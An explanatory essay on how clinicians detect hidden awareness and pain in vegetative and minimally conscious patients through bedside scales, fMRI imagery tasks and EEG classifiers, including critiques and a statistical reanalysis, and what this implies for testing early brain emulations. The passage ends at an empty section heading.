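# Detecting hidden awareness and distress in patients who cannot communicate, and what this implies for test runs of brain emulations

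## Patients who cannot respond, and emulations that might not be able to

People usually judge whether someone else is aware, or in pain, from what that person says and does. A patient answers a question, squeezes a hand on request, or winces when a nurse moves a broken leg. A severe brain injury can take away these signs but leave the patient with some awareness, because it can destroy the nerve pathways that speech and movement depend on. Over roughly the past three decades, doctors and neuroscientists have developed rating scales, brain-scan tests and pain scales to identify these patients.

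The same difficulty may arise for brain emulations, computer models meant to reproduce a particular brain's components and causal dynamics closely enough to reproduce its functions. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The first attempts would probably be faulty, and a faulty emulation might conceivably feel something but have no working way to show it. Medicine has long looked for awareness and pain in people who cannot report them, so its methods are an obvious place to start. For now, researchers can only infer from patients whether those methods would work on an emulation.

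### Coma, vegetative state and minimally conscious state

Neurologists sort these conditions by wakefulness and awareness. A patient in a coma has neither. Coma lasts days or weeks at most, according to *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, a paper that argued for renaming the vegetative state. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes, yawn, and go through cycles of sleep and waking, but show no behavioural sign of awareness. The state can be a stage on the way to recovery, or it can last for decades. Hawkins (2026), a palliative care specialist, notes in *Can she hear me?* that these patients may also grimace or cry, and that many clinicians take this for reflex.

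Patients in a minimally conscious state show inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following a moving mirror with their eyes or sometimes obeying a command, but they cannot functionally communicate. In locked-in syndrome, awareness is intact, but damage, usually to the brainstem, paralyses almost the whole body. Most patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and can converse by code once somebody notices this.

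The vegetative state is hard to distinguish from the minimally conscious state. *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* points out that doctors diagnose the vegetative state entirely on negative evidence, the lack of purposeful responses, and that the examiner has to decide which movements were purposeful. Paralysis, a breathing tube or drowsiness can hide a response that would have changed the diagnosis. Some patients have covert awareness, meaning awareness that their behaviour does not show at all. Clinicians call it cognitive motor dissociation when a patient does not respond to commands at the bedside but does on a brain scan or EEG. Hawkins cites figures indicating that up to one in four apparently vegetative patients may respond in this way.

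### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and the 41% figure

The standard bedside instrument is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. An examiner follows fixed procedures to score six subscales (auditory, visual, motor, oromotor and verbal, communication, arousal), for a total between 0 and 23. A response must recur before it counts. For example, the patient must correctly follow a spoken command on three out of four trials.

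One sign of awareness on one subscale is enough to move a patient out of the vegetative category, whatever their total score. A patient who holds their gaze on an object and does almost nothing else counts as minimally conscious, even though their total is much lower than the 9 points a patient would get from the highest score consistent with a vegetative diagnosis on every subscale.

The often repeated claim that bedside diagnosis misses awareness about 40% of the time comes largely from work with this scale. *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009) covered 103 patients in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres. Each patient's clinical team first agreed on a diagnosis from daily observation, and an experienced rater then applied the scale once. Of the 44 patients whom the staff had unanimously called vegetative,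 18 (41%) showed signs of awareness. Staff most often missed eye movements, which were the sign in eight of the 18. The error was more common in long-standing cases (14 of 29) than in recent ones (4 of 15). Two studies from the 1990s had found similar rates, 37% and 43%. Still, 44 patients is a small group, and the 95% interval around 41% runs from about 28% to 56%.

Another weakness is that the raters knew what the staff had concluded and may have looked harder for signs of awareness in patients already labelled vegetative, which would raise the number of misdiagnoses found. Using a single session probably lowered that number, since alertness fluctuates and one bad hour can hide a response. *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared staff diagnoses with repeated assessments.

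### Sensitivity, specificity and false calls

The Belgian counts also illustrate how researchers score any test of this kind. Here the test is the staff's opinion that a patient is aware, and the scale's result is taken as the truth. The table leaves out 18 patients on whom the staff disagreed, 16 of whom showed signs of awareness.

| Staff's diagnosis | Aware on the scale | Not aware on the scale |
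|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 41 | 0 |
| Vegetative | 18 | 26 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, here 41 of 59, or 69%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 26 of 26. The false-call rate is how often a test is positive when the thing tested for is absent or, in tests that ask the patient to do something, when no command was given. It is zero here, but that is weak reassurance with only 26 patients, because a true rate of 11% would still produce no false calls about one time in twenty.

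The 41%, unlike these numbers, is the share of "vegetative" diagnoses that were wrong (18 of 44). The staff missed 31% of the aware patients (18 of 59). The share of wrong diagnoses depends on how many patients in the group are aware, so it can't be assumed to hold at another hospital, let alone for another kind of subject.

The column headings are the larger problem, because the scale measures only what a patient does. An aware patient who cannot move at all would be counted among the 26. Brain scans also miss some aware patients. Hawkins describes a patient who failed a scan test in which she had to imagine a movement. She later recovered enough to communicate, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

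### What functional MRI and EEG measure

Functional MRI detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in some part of the brain work harder, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the cells use. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the scanner picks up a small change in signal in that spot. The image consists of blocks a few millimetres across, and each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Functional MRI is good at showing where activity happened, but it can't show exactly when because the signal peaks around five seconds later. The patient has to travel to the scanner and lie still in it, which rules out some of the people doctors would most like to test.

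EEG (electroencephalography) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp, measured in millionths of a volt. They arise when large numbers of neurons in the brain's outer layer receive input together, so that their currents add up. EEG follows changes from one millisecond to the next, and a technician can wheel the equipment to the bed. But the skull and scalp blur the signal, activity deep in the brain hardly reaches the electrodes, and a blink or a clenched jaw can produce a larger voltage than the brain does.

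### Nociception, pain and distress

Finding out that a patient is aware does not settle whether the patient is suffering, which requires distinguishing nociception, pain and distress. Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, and it can happen without anything being felt. A person with a completely severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick and feel nothing, because the reflex runs through the cord below the injury. Pain is a feeling, and an amputee can have burning pain in a missing foot even though no harmful stimulus reaches that foot. Distress is any felt state that is bad for the one who has it, including pain, fear and panic. Someone who wakes during surgery, paralysed by the anaesthetist's drugs, may feel no pain but be terrified.

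How much of this applies to vegetative patients is disputed. In 1994 an American task force of medical societies held that these patients "lack the cerebral cortical capacity to be conscious of pain". Hawkins rejects that certainty, partly because so many of the diagnoses are wrong and partly because some neuroscientists think structures beneath the cortex also contribute to feeling. Hawkins also objects to treating nociception as a stand-in for suffering, since a patient with no painful injury could still be afraid. The objection seems right, and it would apply to an emulation too. Activity in a simulated pain pathway would be evidence of nociception, but it would not be enough to show that the emulation felt pain.

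### What an emulation is, and why it might be mute

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

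On the summary page *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues require a "minimal brain emulation" to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent different cell types and run at the timescale of individual nerve impulses. A model can meet these criteria without being faithful, and developers can find out how faithful it is only by running it and comparing it with the animal.

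A test run is a trial of an emulation whose fidelity is not yet established. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method that consists of such runs. Researchers build a model, compare its activity with recordings that were not used to build it or observe its behavior in a simulated body, then correct the model and repeat the process. The first runs will therefore involve models with undiscovered faults. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics outside their survey, so they do not address what such a run might be like for the emulation, if it is like anything.

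An early emulation could lack speech and movement for several reasons. The simplest is that nobody gives it a body, since comparing it with recorded brain activity does not require one. A less obvious reason is that the wiring diagram it is built from may omit a connection needed for movement. This happened in a fruit fly model described in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 172,433 neurons using a connectome, or wiring diagram, of a fly's brain and nerve cord. In a living fly, an approaching object excites a large neuron called the giant fiber, which triggers the escape jump. In the model, the giant fiber fired around 45 times a second, but the motor neuron for the jump stayed silent. Living flies connect the two cells through electrical junctions, which the connectome leaves out. It contains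 only 13 ordinary synapses between them, about 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. When Minnick and colleagues added a substitute connection by hand, the motor neuron fired in response.

So the command was present without the movement, roughly as in cognitive motor dissociation. This comparison draws on the clinical evidence and concerns only that pattern; there is no evidence that this network feels anything. The same model shows another way an emulation can be unable to respond. Neurons that make a living fly walk backward did excite some of the leg motor neurons, but the rule connecting the network to its simulated body turns all leg activity into forward steps, so the body could not have walked backward whatever the network was doing.

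Lifelike behaviour does not guarantee fidelity either. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless.

### How far the field has come

Zanichelli and colleagues follow five species. The table gives their figures, except for the size of the mouse model, which comes from the Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle.

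| Species | Neurons | Map of individual synapses | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | Complete | Crawling toward a chemical, using 136 detailed neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Particular circuits, such as eye-movement control |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, including feeding and grooming circuits |
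| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Parts of cortex, about 230,000 neurons in one case |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Full-scale networks without a synapse map |

Emulation is advancing fastest in the fly. A 2024 model of the fly's whole brain, with a single adjustable parameter, got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Minnick and colleagues have since put their untrained network into a simulated body, where it reached 95% of odour sources. A version with shuffled connections reached only 18%, so the network's performance depended on its wiring. At a neuroscience meeting in November 2026, researchers presented a fly model that links each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*).

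Public claims about emulation have gone beyond what has been achieved. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly (The Transmitter, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*), though its own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the same work a first step. By September, amateurs were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and at least one onlooker worried that the flies were being tortured. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that no one has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find had no full loop from sensation to movement.

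Missing data is the main thing holding the field back. A wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how each cell behaves electrically, or what the slower chemical signals do. These gaps can cause gross malfunctions. In the network built by Minnick and colleagues, an odour activated 68% of the cells in the fly's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. They had to reduce one class of synapse to about a seventh of its strength to bring the figure into the living fly's range.

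Computing power is a smaller obstacle to emulating a human brain than it may seem. One group has run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons on some 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time. But the group inferred the network's connections from brain scans, so it is not an emulation in the sense above. Mapping the real connections within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full zebrafish and fly emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. If they are right, whoever runs the first human emulation will have no complete record of the original brain's activity to check it against.

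## Asking for a thought inside a brain scanner

A bedside examiner asks the patient to move. Some patients who cannot move might still be able to think of something on request, and a scanner could detect the accompanying brain activity. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues tried this with a young woman in a vegetative state and reported the result in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (*Science*, 2006). When they told her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity looked like that of healthy people following the same instruction. This was a command-following test, in which researchers ask for a mental act and look for the matching brain activity.

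### The tennis and house tasks

The test needs mental tasks that almost anyone can do while lying still, and that researchers can tell apart in one person's scans, not just in a group average. Mélanie Boly, Owen and colleagues tried several candidates on 34 healthy volunteers in *When thoughts become action* (2007). Imagining playing tennis and imagining walking through one's own house worked best. Picturing familiar faces and singing silently produced less consistent patterns of brain activity.

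Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, a strip of cortex on the inner surface of each frontal lobe that helps prepare movements. Imagining a walk through the house activates the parahippocampal gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which responds to places and scenes. The two regions are several centimetres apart, so they are easy to distinguish even at the coarse resolution of functional MRI.

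Monti and colleagues (2010), in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, used the procedure on a larger scale. Before the scan, they described two tasks to each person. The tennis task was to imagine standing on a court and swinging an arm to hit the ball back to an instructor. The navigation task was to imagine walking from room to room at home, or through the streets of a familiar city, and to picture everything along the way. In the scanner, the word "tennis" or "navigation" started 30 seconds of imagery, and "relax" started 30 seconds of rest. Each scan contained five such rounds because the signal changes by only about one percent, too little for a single round to stand out from the noise.

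The analysis compares imagery with rest in each small cube of tissue and yields a z value, which is the size of the difference divided by its uncertainty. Monti and colleagues required a z above 2.3, which noise alone exceeds about once in a hundred times. Each region contains many cubes, so a few would pass by chance. They therefore counted only clusters of neighbouring cubes so large that noise would produce one less than 5% of the time. They also searched only the two regions, which reduced the number of false positives expected by chance.

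A patient passes by showing the same pattern as healthy volunteers, with activity in the supplementary motor area when asked to imagine tennis and in the parahippocampal gyrus when asked to imagine navigation. Researchers use the volunteers as the calibration group to set the marker's threshold. Unlike the patients, the volunteers can say afterwards that they did imagine tennis.

### The first patient, and the next 54

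Owen's patient was 23 and had been unresponsive for the five months since a traffic accident. Her brain activity during both tasks was indistinguishable from that of 12 volunteers. Owen and colleagues concluded that her cooperation was "a clear act of intention" and that it "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware".

To find out how common such responses are, Monti and colleagues scanned 54 patients at two referral centres, in Cambridge and in Liège, Belgium. On admission, 23 had a diagnosis of vegetative state and 31 of minimally conscious state. Five responded, including four who had been diagnosed as vegetative. All five had brain injuries from a blow to the head rather than from another cause, such as loss of oxygen.

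Even if none of the 54 patients could do the task, at the 5% threshold two or three would be expected to show a cluster in the tennis region by chance, and only five did. But four of those five also showed the navigation pattern, and chance would rarely produce both in the same patient.

The researchers then tested the five again at the bedside and found some sign of awareness in three, including two of those admitted as vegetative. In some patients, then, the scan prompted a more careful examination that revealed what the first had missed. No examiner could find any voluntary behaviour in the remaining two. The scan was the only evidence of their awareness, and these are the patients who fit the label of cognitive motor dissociation.

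### Turning imagery into yes and no

If analysts can distinguish imagined tennis from imagined navigation on a scan, a patient can use one for "yes" and the other for "no". Monti and colleagues asked a question before each scan and told the person which imagined scene meant which answer. During the scan, the researchers said only "answer" and "relax". The person imagined the chosen scene for 30 seconds, rested for 30 seconds, and repeated this, so one answer took about five minutes. The analysts then compared the activity in both regions with that person's earlier tennis and navigation scans to see which it matched more closely.

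Sixteen volunteers answered three questions each, such as whether they had any brothers, and the analysts decoded all 48 answers correctly. This result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

The researchers tried the method on one patient, a man whose doctors had diagnosed a permanent vegetative state 17 months after a traffic accident and confirmed it about two years later. They asked him six questions about his own life. When asked whether his father's name was Alexander, he correctly produced the pattern for "yes", and when asked whether it was Thomas, he produced the pattern for "no". The scans gave correct answers to five of the questions. On the sixth, neither region showed much activity, so the method gave no answer. Guessing would get five out of five right once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. Nobody managed to communicate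 with him at the bedside, before or after the scans.

Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, argue that imagining tennis or navigation is a poor way to signal yes or no. The supplementary motor area also responds to language and many other mental operations, so thinking about the question could disturb the answer. Imagining tennis also requires the patient to understand the concept and recall what the game involves. They suggest having the patient imagine waving the right or left hand, which is simpler and makes the two answers equally hard to give.

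### Asking a patient about pain

The researchers could check the answers about the father's name. The method is more useful for questions that only the patient can answer, most obviously whether they are in pain.

Scott Routley, a Canadian man, suffered a severe brain injury in a car accident. A neurologist examined him every year and always found him vegetative, while his parents insisted that he was communicating, according to *Beyond words*, in the Canadian magazine Maclean's. Owen, who had moved to the University of Western Ontario, scanned him in February 2012, twelve years after the accident. After dozens of repetitions of the imagery tasks, Owen asked him questions, which he could answer by imagining tennis for "yes" or the house for "no". According to an account on a University of Oxford website, Owen asked several questions in two versions, so that the correct answer was "yes" to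 one and "no" to the other. Routley answered that his name was Scott and not Mike, that he was in a hospital and not a supermarket, and that the year was 2012 and not 1999. He also identified his care worker, whom he had met only after the accident. When Owen asked whether he was in pain, he answered "no".

BBC News' *Vegetative patient Scott Routley says 'I'm not in pain'* reports that Routley was the first uncommunicative patient with severe brain damage to give an answer relevant to his own care. His bedside assessments continued to suggest a vegetative state even after the scans. The same report describes a second Canadian, Steven Graham, who answered "yes" when asked whether his sister had a daughter. The niece was born after his accident, so he must have learned of her since.

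In an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Lynne Turner-Stokes and fellow specialists questioned whether the two Canadians in the BBC documentary were really vegetative. Walsh, Simmonds and colleagues (2013) objected, in *Panorama responds to editorial on fMRI for vegetative and minimally conscious states*, that the critics had judged the patients from an hour of television. In the reply, which Discover magazine quotes, they argued that an experienced neurologist has to make the diagnosis in person. The dispute affects how badly the bedside examination had failed Routley, but his answer about pain would be just as valuable if he were minimally conscious.

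The value of that answer depends mostly on the questions around it. Routley's correct replies about his name, the place and the year are evidence that he could use the code, and the reversed pairs rule out the possibility that he gave the same answer every time. He also had to imagine the house to answer "no", so if he had fallen asleep, he would have given no answer instead of denying pain.

A single reply is still weak evidence. Suppose patient and decoder together get 90% of answers right, and that pain and no pain were equally likely before the question. One "no" then leaves a 10% chance that the patient is in pain. A second, independent "no" lowers it to about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Nachev and Hacker say that an exchange of yes-or-no questions such as "Are you in pain?" has to be long before anyone can trust it. Repeating the same wording would not reveal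 a patient who is stuck on one answer, so it would also help to ask the question the other way round ("Are you comfortable?"). BBC News does not mention how often Owen repeated the pain question, or whether he reversed it.

Repeating a question would not remove every error. Nachev and Hacker point out that an outsider cannot distinguish a patient who misunderstands the question from one who understands it but mixes up the code for answering. A patient who took "pain" to mean the pain of the accident would give consistent but misleading answers.

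Even a reliable "no" applies only to the time of the scan and to what the patient was asked. Routley's answer concerned physical pain. He might have been frightened, bored or lonely, and the scanner would not have picked that up unless somebody asked. Doctors also can't infer much about other patients from his answer. Severe pain makes it hard to concentrate, so patients in the worst pain may be the least able to answer by holding an image in mind for 30 seconds. That is an inference from how the test works, and nobody has measured the effect.

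Within those limits, such an answer has an advantage over any measurement of pain-related brain activity, because it is testimony. Nachev and Hacker, severe critics of the scanner test, hold that no brain measurement can overrule a person's sincere report of pain. A coded answer would therefore settle whether the patient is in pain by their own standard, if it really was an answer.

### From following a command to being aware

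The case for awareness in these patients rests on a chain of claims:

1. After the tennis instruction the patient's supplementary motor area becomes active, and after the navigation instruction the parahippocampal gyrus does, repeatedly and for as long as the instruction applies.
2. Healthy people show this pattern when they do the imagining, and do not show it when they merely hear the words.
3. The best explanation of the patient's activity is therefore that the patient is imagining what the instruction asked for.
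4. Starting to imagine something on request, keeping it up and stopping on request takes comprehension, memory and a decision to cooperate.
5. Someone who does all that is aware.

Critics have mostly attacked the middle of this chain. *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Greenberg, 2007) points out that each of Owen's instructions ended with the thing to be imagined. The last word might have set off the activity by itself, without any decision by the patient, since words and sentences can activate the brains of people who are clearly unconscious. Greenberg proposed two checks. One was a sentence with the same word but no instruction, such as "Sharleen was playing tennis". The other was the instruction "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis". A patient who understood it should show the house pattern, while one who was only reacting to the last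 word should show the tennis pattern.

Nachev and Husain (2007), in a second comment under the same title, argued that even if imagining tennis produces a certain brain activity, something else might produce it too. They wanted Owen to compare "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis", so that both instructions would contain the same key words. They also saw no evidence that the patient had made a decision. If her brain had not responded, nobody would have concluded that she was refusing to cooperate, so in their view the experiment did not test whether she could choose.

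Nachev later developed the argument with Hacker. The supplementary motor area becomes active when people imagine almost any action, hold back from acting, or watch someone else act, and even when they are shown action-related stimuli too brief to notice. Nachev and Hacker add evidence from patients with damage to one parietal lobe, who can fail to see an object on one side when another appears on the opposite side. Their visual areas still respond strongly to the unseen object. If those patients had been unable to speak, their scans would have suggested that they saw it.

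This evidence shows that activity in the right brain area is not enough to establish awareness. It weakens Owen's inference less, because his inference also relies on when the activity occurs and whether it matches the instructions as they change.

### Whether the words alone could do it

In their reply, Owen's group first pointed to how long the response lasted. A word normally produces a brief response, while the patient's activity continued for the full 30 seconds and stopped when she was told to rest. Nachev and Husain had already objected that the blood-oxygen signal changes too slowly for duration to settle the question. They are partly right, because the signal after a brief event takes perhaps 15 or 20 seconds to fade, and a statistical model built for 30-second blocks can mistake a burst at the start for sustained activity. But plotting the signal over time shows whether it lasts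 until the end of the block.

The group also ran a version of Greenberg's first check. Healthy volunteers heard sentences that contained the key words but gave no instruction, such as "The man enjoyed playing tennis", and showed no sustained activity in the relevant regions. This supports the claim that words alone do not produce the pattern in a healthy brain. Nachev and Hacker's central objection is that an injured brain might respond differently. To know how often a test is wrong, researchers have to compare it with an independent standard in the kind of patient they mean to use it on. No such standard exists for unresponsive patients, and results from healthy volunteers cannot replace it, because the dispute is about whether the two groups respond alike.

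They also describe a patient who would pass the test without deserving to be called conscious. This "asymptotic perseverator" can only repeat the activity named in the last instruction until another instruction arrives. Such a patient is plausible, since people with frontal lobe damage do get stuck repeating actions, and sustained activity cannot rule this out. But even the perseverator has to get from the word "tennis" to the right kind of imagining, so the example weakens the claim that patients decide freely more than the claim that they understand the instruction.

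The yes-or-no experiment is a much better reply, although it was designed for communication. The cue was the word "answer" for both images, so it could not have triggered one pattern rather than the other. To produce the tennis pattern after a question about his father's name, the man had to understand the question, recall the name, remember that tennis meant "yes" and then imagine playing tennis. He also had two options and picked different ones at different times, which provides much of the evidence of choice that Nachev and Husain had asked for.

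Lorina Naci and Owen obtained similar evidence in 2013 with a different task. Patients heard the words "yes" and "no", repeated among spoken digits, and counted the one that matched their answer. Both words were always in the recording, so the difference in brain activity had to come from the patient's attention. Two patients answered questions this way, including one who had been diagnosed as vegetative.

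*Cogito ergo sum by MRI*, the editorial published alongside the 54-patient study, nevertheless repeated Nachev and Husain's objection as a "potential logical flaw" (*Cogito ergo sum by MRI*, 2010). The objection was reasonable for most of the patients, because the neutral cue guards against this flaw only for those who answered questions. For Owen's first patient, and for the four others who passed in 2010, the evidence is still sustained activity and control experiments with healthy people. That evidence is good, but "beyond any doubt" was too strong.

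Some critics doubt that doing the task shows awareness. Nachev and Hacker credit a patient only with abilities the patient has displayed. They argue that six correct answers about major events in one's life are evidence of the modest abilities needed to give them, and that a simple computer program could do as much. They contrast this with the case of Jean-Dominique Bauby, a locked-in patient who dictated a book by blinking, because no simple mechanism could explain that output. In a 2006 reaction circulated by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, one scientist similarly argued that if recognising words or responding to a command in a patterned way were enough for consciousness, the computer on the scientist's desk would be conscious.

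Doctors count a patient who reliably moves a hand on command as at least minimally conscious, without first asking for a book as this standard does. If moving a hand on command is good evidence of awareness, imagining something on command should be too, provided the imagining really took place. The patient also has a human brain that was conscious before the injury, which makes awareness a more likely explanation than it would be for a program. An emulation would have no such history of its own, so the computer objection would carry more weight against a command-following test passed by an emulation. This is an inference from the clinical debate, since nobody has run the test on an emulation.

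### Why failing the test is not evidence of unawareness

Monti and colleagues scanned 31 minimally conscious patients, all of whom had already shown signs of awareness at the bedside, and 30 failed the test. Some may have been able to follow an object with their eyes but not a spoken command. Because the test missed nearly everyone in a group known to have some awareness, failing it cannot show that a patient has none.

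To pass, a patient must hear the instruction over the scanner's noise and understand it. Damage to the brain's language areas can prevent understanding while leaving other experience intact. The patient must then remember the task through several minutes of alternating cues and sustain attention for 30 seconds at a time. The hospital's schedule fixes the time of the scan, though the patient's alertness may come and go. In the yes-or-no version, the patient must also remember a code and keep a question in mind.

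The patient must also be able to form the image, and the resulting activity must appear where the analysts look for it, but an injury may have destroyed or displaced that part of the cortex. Head movement can also spoil the recording. EEG versions of the test spare the patient the trip to a scanner, but they require many of the same abilities. A patient may therefore try to do the task without producing a detectable response. Hawkins's patient failed an imagery test and later said that she had been trying.

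Finally, the patient has to be willing. Healthy volunteers have agreed to take part and know why they are there, but a patient may wake in a loud tube, unable to move, and hear a stranger talking about tennis. Someone who is terrified, in too much pain to concentrate or unwilling to cooperate will produce the same blank result as someone who feels nothing.

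## Asking for a thought with EEG at the bedside

Researchers can also test command-following with EEG, and because the equipment comes to the bed, they can repeat the test as often as the patient's condition allows. Columbia Magazine's *A Physician's Journey into the Minds of Coma Patients* describes how Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University tested Nick LaRock once or twice a day. They played recorded requests through earbuds, such as to squeeze and then relax his right hand. Sensors on his scalp recorded his brain activity, and a program searched it for signs that he had understood. His parents agreed to the tests knowing that the results would not affect his care, because the technique was still experimental.

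### How a recording becomes a verdict

Moving a hand, or only imagining the movement, weakens certain brain rhythms over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. These rhythms run at roughly 7 to 30 cycles a second. The drop is usually too small to read off a single attempt, so researchers give the same commands dozens of times and then proceed in five steps:

1. They cut the recording into trials, one for each command or cue.
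2. They reduce each trial to a set of numbers, called features. These usually give the strength of the signal at each electrode in several frequency bands.
3. They give some of the trials, labelled "move" or "rest", to a classifier. This is a program that looks for the weighting of the features that best separates the two labels.
4. They apply those weights to trials the classifier has not seen, and count how many it labels correctly.
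5. They work out how often guessing would do as well.

Some versions of the test compare two imagined movements instead of movement and rest, but the steps are the same. The fifth step matters most with these patients, because they cannot tell anyone whether they were doing the task.

### Three patients out of sixteen

In 2011 Damian Cruse, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* that 3 of 16 vegetative patients passed an EEG test of this kind. Each block of trials began with an instruction to imagine moving either the right hand or the toes whenever a tone sounded. Fifteen tones followed, 3 to 6.5 seconds apart. Nobody repeated the instruction during the block, so the patient had to remember it. Most patients completed four to eight pairs of blocks.

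Cruse and colleagues described each trial by 30,000 features (four frequency bands, 25 electrodes and 300 moments in time), but no patient had many more than 200 usable trials. With so many more features than trials, a classifier can nearly always find some combination that separates its training examples. They therefore held back one hand block and the neighbouring toe block, trained the classifier on the rest, tested it on that pair, and repeated this until they had tested every pair.

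The classifier labelled 61%, 71% and 78% of the trials correctly in the three patients judged aware. The test missed three of 12 healthy volunteers, all of whom were certainly awake and able to cooperate.

Cruse and colleagues used the binomial distribution to test whether such scores beat chance. This formula gives the probability of getting a particular number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The best patient got 75 of 96 trials correct, and by this formula guessing would do at least as well about three times in 100 million. But the formula holds only if the trials are independent, as coin tosses are.

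### Why neighbouring trials are not separate coin tosses

Suppose an unaware patient hears four test blocks of 15 tones each. The patient's jaw muscles are tense in some blocks and relaxed in others, at random, and the electrodes pick up the tension. The classifier has learned from earlier blocks, by chance, to associate tension with "hand". It will label all 15 trials in a block the same way, so it gets the whole block either right or wrong.

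In effect there have been four coin tosses. The chance of getting at least three of them right is 5 in 16, or 31%, so nearly a third of unaware patients would pass the test. But an analyst who counts trials would see at least 45 correct out of 60 and, using the binomial formula, calculate the chance of an unaware patient passing as about 1 in 15,000.

Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013), in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, argued that something like this had happened. Cruse's group gave them the recordings of all 16 patients and five of the volunteers, along with the analysis software. Blocks of the same task looked alike in the volunteers, but in the three patients who had passed, the blocks differed by more than could be explained by measurement error. One typical patient's recording also contained muscle activity that rose and fell from block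 to block.

The patients' scores were also too extreme in both directions. Two patients scored so far below 50% (39% and 41%) that the binomial formula would have counted those results as significant too. Slow drift can make a classifier do worse than guessing, but following a command cannot. Goldfine and colleagues also tested the classifier on hand and toe blocks from different parts of the session. As the blocks got further apart, accuracy fell to chance for one of the three patients and below chance for another.

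Goldfine's group replaced the binomial formula with a permutation test, which keeps the trials of each block together, relabels whole blocks at random as "hand" or "toe", and reruns the classification. If drift produced the original score, many of the random labellings should score just as well. The table gives results from *Webappendix for Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* for the three patients who had originally passed, and for the three volunteers who had passed out of the five whose recordings the group received.

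| Person | Trials correct, original method | Probability by chance, binomial | Probability by chance, shuffled blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 61% | 0.0015 | 0.093 |
| Patient 12 | 71% | 0.0000003 | 0.065 |
| Patient 13 | 78% | 0.00000003 | 0.029 |
| Volunteer 1 | 91% | below 10⁻²⁸ | 0.002 |
| Volunteer 2 | 76% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 |
| Volunteer 3 | 65% | 0.00008 | 0.0498 |

Only patient 13 stayed below the usual 5% threshold. Among 16 patients, chance alone would put about one below it, and when Goldfine and colleagues corrected for this, no patient passed. They also ran a simpler analysis for the normal weakening of the rhythms after each tone. All five volunteers showed this weakening in at least one task, including two whom the classifier had missed, but none of the patients did.

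### What the reanalysis leaves open

Cruse and colleagues published a reply alongside the letter. In correspondence recorded in the web appendix, Cruse had also confirmed some errors. One was in a control analysis, which checked that a classifier could not tell hand trials from toe trials in the half-second before a tone. The 2011 paper gave probabilities above 0.05 for all three patients, but patient 13's was actually 0.01. Cruse said the published figure was a typographical error. The problem is less serious than it looks, because a healthy volunteer showed the same effect far more strongly. The volunteer was probably still imagining the previous movement, since the tones were only a few seconds apart.

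The numbers in the appendix also provide a partial defence of the 2011 result. Patient 13 completed four pairs of blocks, which allow only 35 distinct labellings, so the lowest probability the permutation test could return was 1 in 35, or 0.029. Patient 13 got that value because the true labelling beat every alternative. To remain significant after a standard correction for 16 patients, a result would have needed a probability of about 0.003, which requires at least six pairs of blocks. Eleven of the 16 patients had five pairs or fewer, so none of them could have passed alone, however well they followed the instructions.

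It is still unclear whether these three patients were following commands. A positive result needs evidence that drift could not easily have produced, and the 2011 data do not provide it. Goldfine and colleagues do not say that the patients were unaware, and they stress that their tests cannot settle the question for patient 13.

A few long blocks give weak evidence, however many trials they contain. Later studies can reduce this problem considerably by mixing the two commands in random order, because slow drift then affects both about equally. Researchers can also directly measure how often an analysis gives false positives by running it on recordings in which nobody gave a command.

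### Intensive care, and recovery a year later

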